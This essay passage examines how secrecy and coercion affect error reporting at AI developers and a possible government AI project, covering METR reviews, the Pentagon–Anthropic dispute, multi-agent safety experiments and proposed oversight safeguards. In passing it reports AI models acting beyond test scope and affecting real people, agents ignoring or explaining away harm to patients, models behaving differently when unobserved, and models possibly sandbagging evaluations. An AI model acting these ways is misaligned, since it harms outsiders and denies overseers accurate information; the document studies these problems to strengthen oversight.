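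A government body handled a similar incident openly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing, as was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. The institute published a report on August 4 and no longer allows that access by default. This report is stronger evidence of candor than the handling of the setup error in its later test of GPT-6.2 Astra, because the institute's own practice had helped cause harm to outsiders. But the institute evaluates other organizations' models, so it did not have to admit that a model of its own was dangerous.

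### What outside reviewers can see and publish

METR's reviews show how much of a developer's safety evidence reaches the public. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risks from automated R&D were very low. METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with the review.

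In August Anthropic published a new assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026), with some material removed. Three METR researchers compared the company's argument with the fuller internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The researchers tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

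Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic could have stopped METR from saying so, since it had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. This is encouraging, but it depended on the company's goodwill.

For a deeper review that autumn, METR saw much more private information and gained the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including a disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in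 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Better access therefore let one reviewer assess more material but reduced what anyone else could check. Private AI developers already keep secrets from competitors, as governments do from foreign enemies, so a government would be adding to existing secrecy. A classified project could most easily lose the reviewer's right to say publicly that evidence is missing.

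The August report also covered mistakes by Anthropic's own staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including training directly on misaligned behavior and failing to monitor unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. An engineer might hesitate to admit errors like these. At least some people recorded them and allowed them to be published, though outsiders can't tell how many others they left out.

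OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior in September, according to Fortune. Counting such disclosures would not identify the safest company, because a company with better monitoring will find and report more problems. Disclosure also gave Congress information it could use. On September 30, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee about the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems and about wider patterns in such incidents (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

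### What departing staff could say

Private companies have used financial threats to keep staff quiet. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

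Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements. Public exposure changed the policy within days, but only after someone had risked the penalty, and no one knows how many people had kept quiet to avoid it.

In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop punishing criticism about risk. Several signed anonymously, which suggests that they were still afraid after one agreement had ended. In 2026 researchers whom OpenAI had fired accused it of "chilling" safety efforts, The Straits Times reported.

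The threat of losing shares was coercive, but far milder than a threat of prosecution. Kokotajlo could refuse, leave and find other work, and a journalist could lawfully publish the documents. If a government had classified information about the same concerns, both would have faced much greater risks.

### When the staff are AI agents

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, now do much of the work at the leading developers, so an agent may be the first to come across an error. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents handle safety problems as well as one agent working alone.

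In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

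In one version, a single agent built the whole program. In the team version, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coding agents, who could not message each other. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models they used, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

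To find out why, another AI model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than a single agent. Some agents that saw the harm ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job.

| Behaviors taken into account | Single agent's remaining advantage |
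|---|---|
| **None** | 24 points |
| **Testing** | 18 points |
| **Testing and discovery** | 17 points |
| **Testing, discovery and an attempted fix** | 4 points |

These figures combine all five models. The largest drop comes with the attempted fix, so the teams seem to have been weakest at the acting step of the reporting chain. This is a correlation, though, and how much each behavior appears to explain depends on the order in which the analysis adds them.

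The most successful changes put one coding agent in charge of the whole system's safety and let it edit any file, including other agents' work. Teams with this safety lead caught 26 percentage points more of the cases than ordinary teams did, and adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points. Without the specification, the safety lead helped three of the models more reliably than the other two.

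Several more familiar remedies did not reliably help. One was to have agents review each other's work, in some versions with instructions to look for safety problems. Another was to make every agent personally responsible for safety. A third required agents to escalate any concern to the manager, who decided what to do, which is roughly how most official dissent channels work. The manager could inspect the files but had no tools for editing them, which may partly explain why this rule achieved so little.

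In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams again did worse than a single agent, by 3 to 17 points, but this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. Differences in testing, discovery and fixing consistently explained the gap for only one model. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. Adding an ethics lead outside the chain of command raised the ethics scores of teams using the older Opus 4.1 model above the single agent's.

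None of these agents faced a penalty for reporting, and the coding agents shared the same files, so dividing the work was enough to cause the difference without coercion or secrecy. Compartmentalization would probably go further and prevent an agent from testing the whole system, but the experiment did not restrict access in this way.

The study covers only Claude models, and Anthropic researchers helped write it. The AI model that judged the transcripts knew how each program had performed, which might have influenced its judgments, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation. The tasks forced a choice between safety and cost. In real projects, these goals may be easier to reconcile, or managers may be less willing to say that the goals conflict.

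### Government measures, requests and proposals

Governments have so far done much less than some officials have threatened or commentators have proposed. A rule must be enacted before it can have observable effects, and until then it can only change what people expect.

| Government action | Status | Step most exposed | Effect on candor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pentagon dispute with Anthropic** | Threat, then an enacted designation | Telling | Some public dissent observed; silence only expected |
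| **Models on classified networks** | In force under contracts | Noticing | Expected |
| **NSA request on cryptography** | Reported request | Sharing | Access restricted; effect on candor expected |
| **Public stakes and nationalization** | Proposals in the case of AI developers | Passing upward | Expected |
| **Chinese travel limits** | In force | Sharing | Expected |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

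The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department replied that it had no plans for either, and that a private company should not decide what the military may lawfully do. The argument about private companies is serious because voters cannot remove a chief executive the way they can remove a president.

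Anthropic's refusal included a warning about a limit of its own product. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said publicly that frontier models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, after Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

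The company went to court, and in March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures against it. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation made under a different law. An executive considering a similar warning that spring therefore had some reason to expect protection from the courts, but could not be sure of getting it, or of getting it quickly.

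Some AI employees protested publicly, so intimidation alone does not describe the early effects on candor. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in protest. These people could speak and quit because they worked for private firms in a competitive market. Their actions are weak evidence of what they would have done under sequestration. A company that quietly dropped its objections would also have left no comparable evidence.

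Anthropic also kept reporting to the government despite a bitter dispute with the administration. By October 9, it had briefed the White House about its models' misconduct on official websites, though it may have had little choice, since it was notifying the agencies anyway.

### Models on classified networks

Developers find many of their errors by reading transcripts, which they may not be able to do on a classified network. In a March 2026 court filing, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's government business, said that once Claude was running on the military's isolated systems, the company could not see what users typed, switch the model off remotely or change it without the government's cooperation.

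Anthropic made this point to defend itself against the government's suggestion that it might sabotage military operations. The same facts leave a gap in error reporting. Anthropic found its fourth break-in by searching its own records a second time. If Claude made a similar mistake on a classified network, only the government or its contractors could do that search. In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said it could not comment on whether Claude had been used in any specific operation.

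Some contracts may let developers keep seeing more of how their models perform. OpenAI said its agreement with the Pentagon limited its models to cloud systems, kept OpenAI's safety controls running and allowed OpenAI engineers with clearances to stay involved. Those engineers might notice a fault that military users missed, but they would still need permission to describe it to uncleared colleagues who could retrain the model.

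Lack of access almost certainly makes errors harder to notice, but whether it has caused anyone to miss an important one is unknown. The government may monitor the models well, and classified users may report faults to developers through non-public channels. The British institute's report on Mythos 5 shows that officials can catch a model's misconduct themselves.

### The request to pause cryptography research

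In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency also wanted to confine further work to a small team that coordinated with it. The request was not compulsory. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

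Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded on December 5 in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Reporting had worked up to this point. The models found weaknesses, and the companies reported them to officials who could act on them. Sharing the weaknesses was harder, because publishing them could help attackers, but the engineers who maintain the affected systems need to know what to repair.

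Restricting access also has a drawback, because fewer people can check whether a finding is correct or whether a proposed repair works. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, accepted careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries. The case of Oak Ridge's uranium workers shows the danger when people responsible for a system lack knowledge that others in the same program have.

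The companies have restricted access, but any effect on candor is still a prediction. Researchers who expect the government to respond to a report by asking them to stop their work might delay the next report until they have finished. Or they might report sooner, if officials treat them well and the weaknesses get fixed. A few days of public information is too little to tell which will happen.

### Proposals for public ownership

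In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI developer would not by itself stop employees from speaking or leaving, but it would give the government a financial interest in a company it also had to supervise. Officials might then be less eager to pass on news that lowered the company's value. Fisman and Wang found that workers died more often at politically connected Chinese firms, which gives some reason for concern, although those connections were very different from an open shareholding.

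Full nationalization is still debated. After OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, Altman wrote that he had long thought a government project might be the better way to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He did not think it likely on the current path. The Cairo Review predicts that governments will try lesser forms of control before full nationalization.

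The Jerusalem Post reported in November 2026 that Hegseth and other officials had weighed using an emergency law to reinstate Jensen Huang at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models. Deciding who runs a company would affect candor more directly than owning a tenth of it, because managers who owed their jobs to officials would have a reason to tell those officials what they wanted to hear.

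No frontier AI developer has been nationalized, so no one has observed these effects at one. The proposals themselves have not produced a measured change in reporting either. They may already influence staff who expect the government to become their employer, but finding out would require a survey, and the most anxious staff might not answer honestly.

### Travel limits in China

China's restrictions on AI specialists are the clearest case of a government limiting the freedom of people who work for private developers. They began informally. In March 2025 *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. A year later the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had barred two founders of Manus, an AI company started by Chinese entrepreneurs, from leaving China while regulators examined Manus's sale to the American company Meta. The wider limits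 on specialists at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and September's rules on exit bans, extended this approach.

Beijing's motive for restricting travel is understandable, since a researcher who moves abroad can take valuable knowledge along, and the United States has tried to keep advanced chips and expertise from China. But a Chinese engineer who can't attend a foreign conference has fewer chances to learn that another laboratory has seen the same fault, or to warn colleagues about one.

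Engineers may also become less willing to report problems. An engineer who publicly criticized a model's safety might worry that officials would call the criticism a threat to "technological security", especially since the rules define offenses vaguely. Restrictions on the families of some executives make the possible consequences more serious. However, researchers can still move between Chinese firms, so they have more independence than the German specialists on Gorodomlia had.

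There is no public evidence that the limits have reduced internal error reports. Leading Chinese firms still release the weights of some models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can test those models and may find faults that the developers' staff missed or kept to themselves. But outsiders can't see the errors a company made during training, or whether an engineer warned against release.

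## What the record predicts for a state AI project, and which safeguards fit

No government has yet merged its frontier AI developers, so arguments about a national project are forecasts. Most are about security, power or speed, but each plan would also affect who hears about an error and who can make the project correct it.

### Positions on a national project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for a government AI project. In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that American AI companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort that would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and the arrangement to resemble the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing more than outright nationalization.

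Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could stop China from stealing its models. He argues that preventing theft would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and "reduced freedom to leave". He also wants a "sane chain of command". He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to be a decisive weapon, and he would rather trust it to a government restrained by courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders than to a chief executive.

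Theft is a real threat, but spies can get into government projects too, as Klaus Fuchs did. A chain of command does not ensure that bad news reaches the person in charge. Beria's great authority over the Soviet bomb project was one reason Kapitza could not safely criticize him. The limits on leaving have the worst record of anything in Aschenbrenner's plan. Some of the German specialists whom the Soviet Union kept from going home held back their ideas.

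Aschenbrenner wrote that he was "not confident" a government project would handle safety competently, but that startups would do worse. He also thought the project should not be kept secret from Congress, as the Manhattan Project was, and suggested that the Senate confirm its key officials. These measures would give engineers a way to raise warnings outside the executive branch.

Chessen and Martell prefer a public, civilian program modeled on Apollo. They argue that a secret military project would make people suspicious of AI, and that the knowledge has already spread too widely to contain. Their program would fund safety research, alternative technical approaches and civilian uses such as health care, while still protecting expensive models from theft. They are mainly concerned with public trust, not with whether engineers report mistakes. NASA's loss of *Columbia* shows that managers in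 an open program can still ignore their engineers, but openness lets outsiders find some of what the managers missed.

Competing projects could also provide that check. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. The government could write rules to replace some of those checks, but a powerful project could drop a rule more easily than it could get rid of a competitor. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear. A possible compromise is to have rival laboratories inside one secret program, as the United States does with Los Alamos and Livermore, which criticize each other's weapons work.

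*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. Such a partnership would be less secure than a national project but more secure than a company, and having several decision-makers would probably make misuse less likely. Staff could also warn a second government. But allies have reasons to hide errors from each other. Harold Macmillan, for example, withheld the full Windscale report partly because he wanted nuclear cooperation with the United States.

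Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, argues for much more disclosure. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether a secret system was safe, and that a president who already knew about the project would be inclined to treat a whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo wants developers to keep their models' weights secret but publish the models' capabilities and their safety arguments, let at least 10,000 outside researchers study the models under monitoring, and allow employees to criticize the safety arguments in public.

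Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race more dangerous. He changed his mind partly because he expects China to learn the main facts anyway, as the Soviet Union did about the atomic bomb. He accepts that disclosure would help some bad actors, and he is not confident in his specific proposals. The history of outsiders correcting errors supports his general argument for openness, but some findings are safer to share than others. An explanation of why a safety test was invalid would help an attacker much less than a working method for breaking encryption.

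State ownership of AI is still politically disputed. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving a weapon of mass destruction to oligarchs. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that officials would replace competition with political choices, and prefers general regulation and taxes. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, thinks the state should be a referee instead of the main player. Error reporting gives some support to Khanna's view, because a regulator that does not own a project has less reason to be embarrassed by its failures. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and set radiation limits, and Gofman and Tamplin lost its support after they criticized the limits.

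### Predictions for four forms of control

The table compares each form of control with a private frontier developer in 2026, which already keeps secrets from competitors. It assumes that the government makes a merged project secret and adds sequestration or conscription to that secrecy. High confidence means many cases agree and the reason is plain. Moderate confidence means the evidence is good but comes from a rather different setting. Low confidence means the prediction rests mainly on theory, expert judgment or one recent episode.

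| | Secret contract | Compulsory order | Merged national project | Sequestration or conscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting one's own errors** | Little change if managers protect reporters. *Moderate: secret programs with free staff* | Slightly less. *Low: incentive theory* | Less, unless reports are protected. *Moderate: workplace studies and surveys* | Much less for errors that are easy to hide. *Moderate: case histories and theory* |
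| **Passing bad news upward** | Somewhat less where few people can check a manager. *Moderate: the A-12* | Less about whatever the order demands. *Low: incentive theory* | Less. *Moderate: Chinese accident data and case histories* | Much less, except for faults a test will soon expose. *Moderate: case histories* |
| **Outside correction** | Less for the classified part. *High: case histories* | Little change unless the order is secret. *Low: legal reasoning* | Much less. *High: accident records and case histories* | Almost none for years. *High: accident records* |
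| **Dissent** | Continues inside, falls in public. *Moderate: dissenters' cases* | Some open protest and resignations. *Low: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic* | Less, because quitting achieves little. *Moderate: theory and dissenters' cases* | Rare, and mostly from people who are hard to replace. *Moderate: case histories* |
| **Quality of work** | Little change, but slower. *Moderate: reviews of weapons laboratories* | Unclear. *Low: incentive theory* | Unclear, with more resources but fewer rival checks. *Low: expert reviews* | Good where tests expose failure, poor elsewhere. *Moderate: case histories* |

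The safest prediction is that secrecy will reduce correction by outsiders, because people can't correct work they aren't allowed to see. How much harm this does depends on how many capable critics remain inside the project. The size of the other effects is much harder to predict. None of the historical programs counted error reports before and after imposing secrecy or coercion, so "much less" reporting could mean a fall of a third or of nine-tenths.

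An engineer on a secret contract risks prosecution for telling outsiders about a classified test, but not for telling her cleared manager that she set it up wrongly. The table therefore shows little predicted change in how often she reports her own errors. Under sequestration, the official who receives her report may also control where she lives and whether she can see her family.

All the predictions in the column on compulsory orders are low-confidence, because no government has used such an order to make an AI company retrain a model. Protest might increase at first, as it did during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But the people who resign over one order are likely to be the most willing to object to the next, so objections could become rarer even if no one threatens the remaining staff.

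Good managers could prove several of these predictions wrong. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors received many reports of problems despite secrecy and military discipline, though neither program held its engineers against their will.

### How AI differs from bombs and bombers

Errors in AI work should be easier to find because developers keep detailed logs and can repeat many tests. Mayak's investigators never learned who had put plutonium in vessel 18, while Anthropic found its fourth break-in seven months later by returning to its records. Rerunning the test with the faulty time limit would take hours rather than years. A greater chance of discovery should also make hiding errors less attractive. But this works only if people who want the truth can read the logs, and on a classified network they may need permission from the managers who approved the result.

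AI researchers can also find other employers, unless a merger or a travel ban stops them. Automation might weaken that protection too, because a threat to quit matters less if the project can replace its researchers with software. Aschenbrenner expects AI to do most of the labs' work by the time superintelligence arrives.

That software could do some of the reporting. A project could require its AI agents, which have no job or pension to lose, to log every fault they notice. But even unthreatened agents sometimes ignored harm in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, and Mythos 5 was more candid when researchers told it that no outsider was watching. Agents could still be useful for routine checks, such as comparing every test's settings with the written plan, but a person with a career to protect would have to act on the agents' reports.

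Errors are also harder to find in an AI model than in a bomb, because a model may pass its tests and fail only after people start relying on it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research suggesting that models can tell when they are being tested and may deliberately underperform. If so, repeating a test would not reveal the error.

Few outsiders could catch such a mistake. Western engineers doubted the Soviet account of Chernobyl because they understood reactors and could run their own calculations. If one project had the only model of its kind, critics elsewhere would have nothing comparable to study.

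AI research also moves much faster than nuclear engineering. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a project in which AI makes research 30 times faster, and points out that people might have to do 30 times as much reviewing to keep up. At that speed, the project would make as much progress during a 120-day review of an engineer's objection as it once made in almost ten years. She proposes a hard limit on the speed-up, but a government that believed it was in a race would find this difficult to accept.

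Anyone relying on the historical cases would therefore probably overestimate the risk that an AI project loses track of a simple mistake, and underestimate the risk that it misjudges a whole model.

### Seven proposed safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a single project. She proposes seven features that would make one safer.

| Feature | Main contents | How well it fits the record |
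|---|---|---|
| **Information escalation** | Required reports, a dissent channel, emergency messages, whistleblower protection | Well, if staff trust it |
| **Pause protocols** | Any worried staff member can stop a training run | Well for dangers people can see |
| **Board oversight** | Experts approve or block major steps | Well, if the board gets its own information |
| **Audit and risk monitoring** | Separate teams check safety work and estimate risk | Best for errors that staff hide or miss |
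| **Geopolitics division** | Tracks rivals and plans for crises | Indirectly, by correcting false alarms about a race |
| **Verification project** | Develops ways to check international agreements | Little effect on errors inside the project |
| **Automated research plan** | Limits what AI may do and how much it may speed up research | Plausible but untested |

The geopolitics division matters for error reporting because people accept more risk and tolerate fewer delays when they think a rival is about to win. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but by 1961 they had learned that it had four. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the people who estimate China's progress from those building the AI, so that the builders could not exaggerate the threat to justify hurrying.

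She would also separate the staff who estimate risk from those who manage it. A 1983 National Research Council report on chemical hazards, which she cites, called for a clear distinction between the two tasks but did not recommend separating the people who do them, because they might stop talking to each other. Chernobyl supports that concern, because the reactor's designers and operators worked for different ministries. Separate teams would need equal access to the test logs, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests weekly meetings between them.

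### The dissent channel and the surrogate

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel that must resolve objections as well as deliver them. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* compares channels that do this with channels that only deliver objections. American diplomats can send a dissent to the secretary of state's policy staff and usually get an answer within 60 days, but the answer may only restate existing policy. One diplomat who criticized the strategy in Iraq heard long afterward that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop what was already under way.

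The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigates objections from its staff. A panel of at least three people, from outside the objector's chain of command where possible, interviews staff, reads internal documents and writes a report. The objector can suggest candidates for one of the seats. This process suits AI well, because a panel can settle questions such as whether a test had the wrong time limit. Its weakness is that a senior official, usually an office director or regional administrator, then decides on the objection. In an AI project, that decision should go to somebody other than the official who approved the model.

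The process is also slow. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, although the target was 120. An AI project would need an answer within days, or would have to restrict the disputed model until the panel finished.

NRC staff seldom use it. They filed a little over three such objections a year from 2010 to 2018. The agency makes "hundreds if not thousands" of decisions annually, according to NRC (2014). Staff used a simpler process for objecting to draft decisions almost 15 times a year. Some former officials told POGO that low use may mean people feel comfortable objecting informally, while others described a fear of retaliation.

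There is evidence for both explanations. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported that 75 percent of those who answered a survey about objecting to draft decisions said they received poor performance reviews afterward. Yet the NRC as a whole had become more open. Its internal study of reprisals, released in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that 77 percent of staff thought it was safe to speak up in 2015, up from 45 percent in 1998. About a third still believed that using the formal processes would hurt their careers, and about half didn't know.

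By the study's own account, its evidence was limited because few people had ever used these processes and the surveys of objectors recorded beliefs, not proven retaliation. The agency's inspector general had confirmed that several objectors got lower ratings afterward, but could not establish that the objections were the cause. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) drew a harsher conclusion than the study did. All these people could resign and most of their work was not secret, so there is likely to be more fear in a sequestered project than the NRC found.

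The NRC also lets objectors stay anonymous by working through a surrogate, who passes questions and answers between them and the panel. POGO found no other agency that offered this. Hastings-Woodhouse would adopt it, which makes sense given the record of retaliation. But compartmentalization makes anonymity difficult. If only three people had access to the logs of a test, their manager could probably guess who had complained. Routine audits would help hide the source, because an auditor could also have found the problem.

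Contractors need the same access to the channel as employees, since they would probably do much of the work. The NRC's process is open to contractors, but POGO reports that only NRC employees can appeal a decision. Even a well-designed channel depends on leaders' commitment, which a 2013 study for the NRC identified as arguably the most important factor, and leaders can change much faster than procedures.

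### Emergency messages and pauses

For urgent dangers, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy the CRITIC warning system. In the version described in a 1979 document, the National Security Agency sent each message to all its recipients at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. An AI project would have to let contractors write messages too.

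Sending a warning to several people at once prevents one manager from holding it back, as Groves did with Szilard's petition. But fast delivery doesn't help if an engineer doesn't recognize the danger or is afraid to write the message. A system for urgent warnings can also spread a mistake quickly, as the Soviet and American false missile alarms did. The first response should therefore be easy to reverse and do little harm if the warning is wrong.

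A short pause in training is one safeguard that fits. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff pause a training run through a single designated contact. They would have to justify the pause within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The contact would not interact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people.

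Sailors on a carrier's deck have a similar duty, but they can see an aircraft in the wrong place, while an AI engineer may have only an odd pattern in a log. Hastings-Woodhouse also admits that a spy could use the power to delay the project. Staff could instead request a pause and have a safety team decide quickly, but they would again have to persuade someone. Immediate pauses seem better as long as they are short, because an hour's delay does little harm and a saboteur who kept causing pauses would attract attention.

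### A board with binding power

The proposed board would consist mainly of technical experts under civilian leadership. Congress would give it the power to approve or block the training of larger models and their use inside the project. Before each major step, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. If they could not make the case, the project would have to stop.

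Existing boards are weaker than this. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for example, can demand access to weapons sites and require an answer to its recommendations, but the Energy Department can reject them. Even when the department accepted a recommendation about Hanford, the board took eight years to close it. Binding power would therefore help most when leaders know about a problem and prefer to keep going, as the Soviet reactor designers did after Ignalina.

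Hastings-Woodhouse proposes requiring a supermajority for the most consequential steps. With a two-thirds threshold, two members of a five-member board could block a decision. This protects a minority who have noticed a problem, but it also gives impatient officials a reason to appoint members who agree with them. The president would probably nominate the members, and recent dismissals of inspectors general show that legal protection may not keep independent officials in their jobs.

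It would also be hard to find members who understood the work but did not depend on the project, as Macmillan learned after Windscale. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent research groups such as METR. This would get harder if the project hired most of the field and nobody outside could practice on its models.

### The botched test with the safeguards in place

Suppose a project with all seven features runs the hacking test with the mistaken five-hour limit. As before, the required reports don't reveal the error. The risk team enters the score of zero in its estimate. The board reads a well-organized safety case and approves wider use, so the safeguards have so far only made the false result look more official.

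An engineer then finds the error in the logs. She can ask a surrogate to raise it, and a panel can confirm it in an afternoon by repeating one run without the limit. Her power to pause may not cover this case, since Hastings-Woodhouse describes it mainly as a way to stop training, and this model is already in use. The project should also let staff suspend a model's wider use. The board could then withdraw its approval even if a minister objected.

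If staff are afraid to speak, the audit team matters more than the dissent channel. In the earlier illustration, fear meant that staff reported only three in ten of the errors they knew about, and the project corrected about 18 percent of all its errors. A better channel that doubled reporting to six in ten would raise the share corrected to 35 percent. An audit team that independently found and reported half of all errors would raise it to 45 percent, even if staff stayed just as afraid. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a project shouldn't rely only on encouraging people to speak.

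The easiest protection would be to try the test on a model that should pass it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed more than five hours even on its quickest successful run, so it too would have scored zero, and the staff would have known that the test was broken. The board could require this check in every safety case.

The largest gap is in sharing the lesson outside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would send reports to the project's leaders, auditors and risk team, but not to other companies and countries, which may have copied the same faulty test. Kokotajlo's plan to publish safety arguments would reach them. A classified project could at least release a short notice that describes the mistake but leaves out how the model broke into the network.

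### Warning signs

Falling error reports are most worrying when activity is rising. If staff filed 200 reports during 10,000 test runs one year and 150 during 30,000 the next, the rate would fall from 20 per thousand runs to 5. Better software could explain some of that drop, and the project would need audits or planted faults to find out how much.

The content of reports can change before their number does. Short confessions that blame one person's carelessness without explaining the cause suggest that people are trying to close cases quickly. Perfect scores should also prompt a check, as they should have at Malmstrom. Another reason to check is a long period in which reports reach the top but no model is delayed, no test is repeated and no objection succeeds.

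Staff surveys can give an early warning, and so can low response rates. The NRC noted in its study that response rates had fallen, and suggested that staff might be dissatisfied with how managers had responded to earlier surveys. High scores can be misleading if staff doubt that their answers are private. Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers auditors say* reports that a contractor's employee at Hanford said specific survey answers could be traced to the people who gave them. After the survey was revised, the employee heard that managers were pressing staff for favorable replies. Government auditors found that the Energy Department had punished contractors for retaliation only three times. If a project keeps receiving complaints of retaliation but never penalizes a manager, its staff have little reason to believe its promises.

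Outsiders would see much less, but they could check whether the project still published incident summaries and whether those summaries ever included a mistake that made a model look safer than it was. They could also ask outside reviewers whether they still had the right to say that important evidence was missing. If a reviewer who used to answer that question no longer can, Congress should send someone with a security clearance to find out why.
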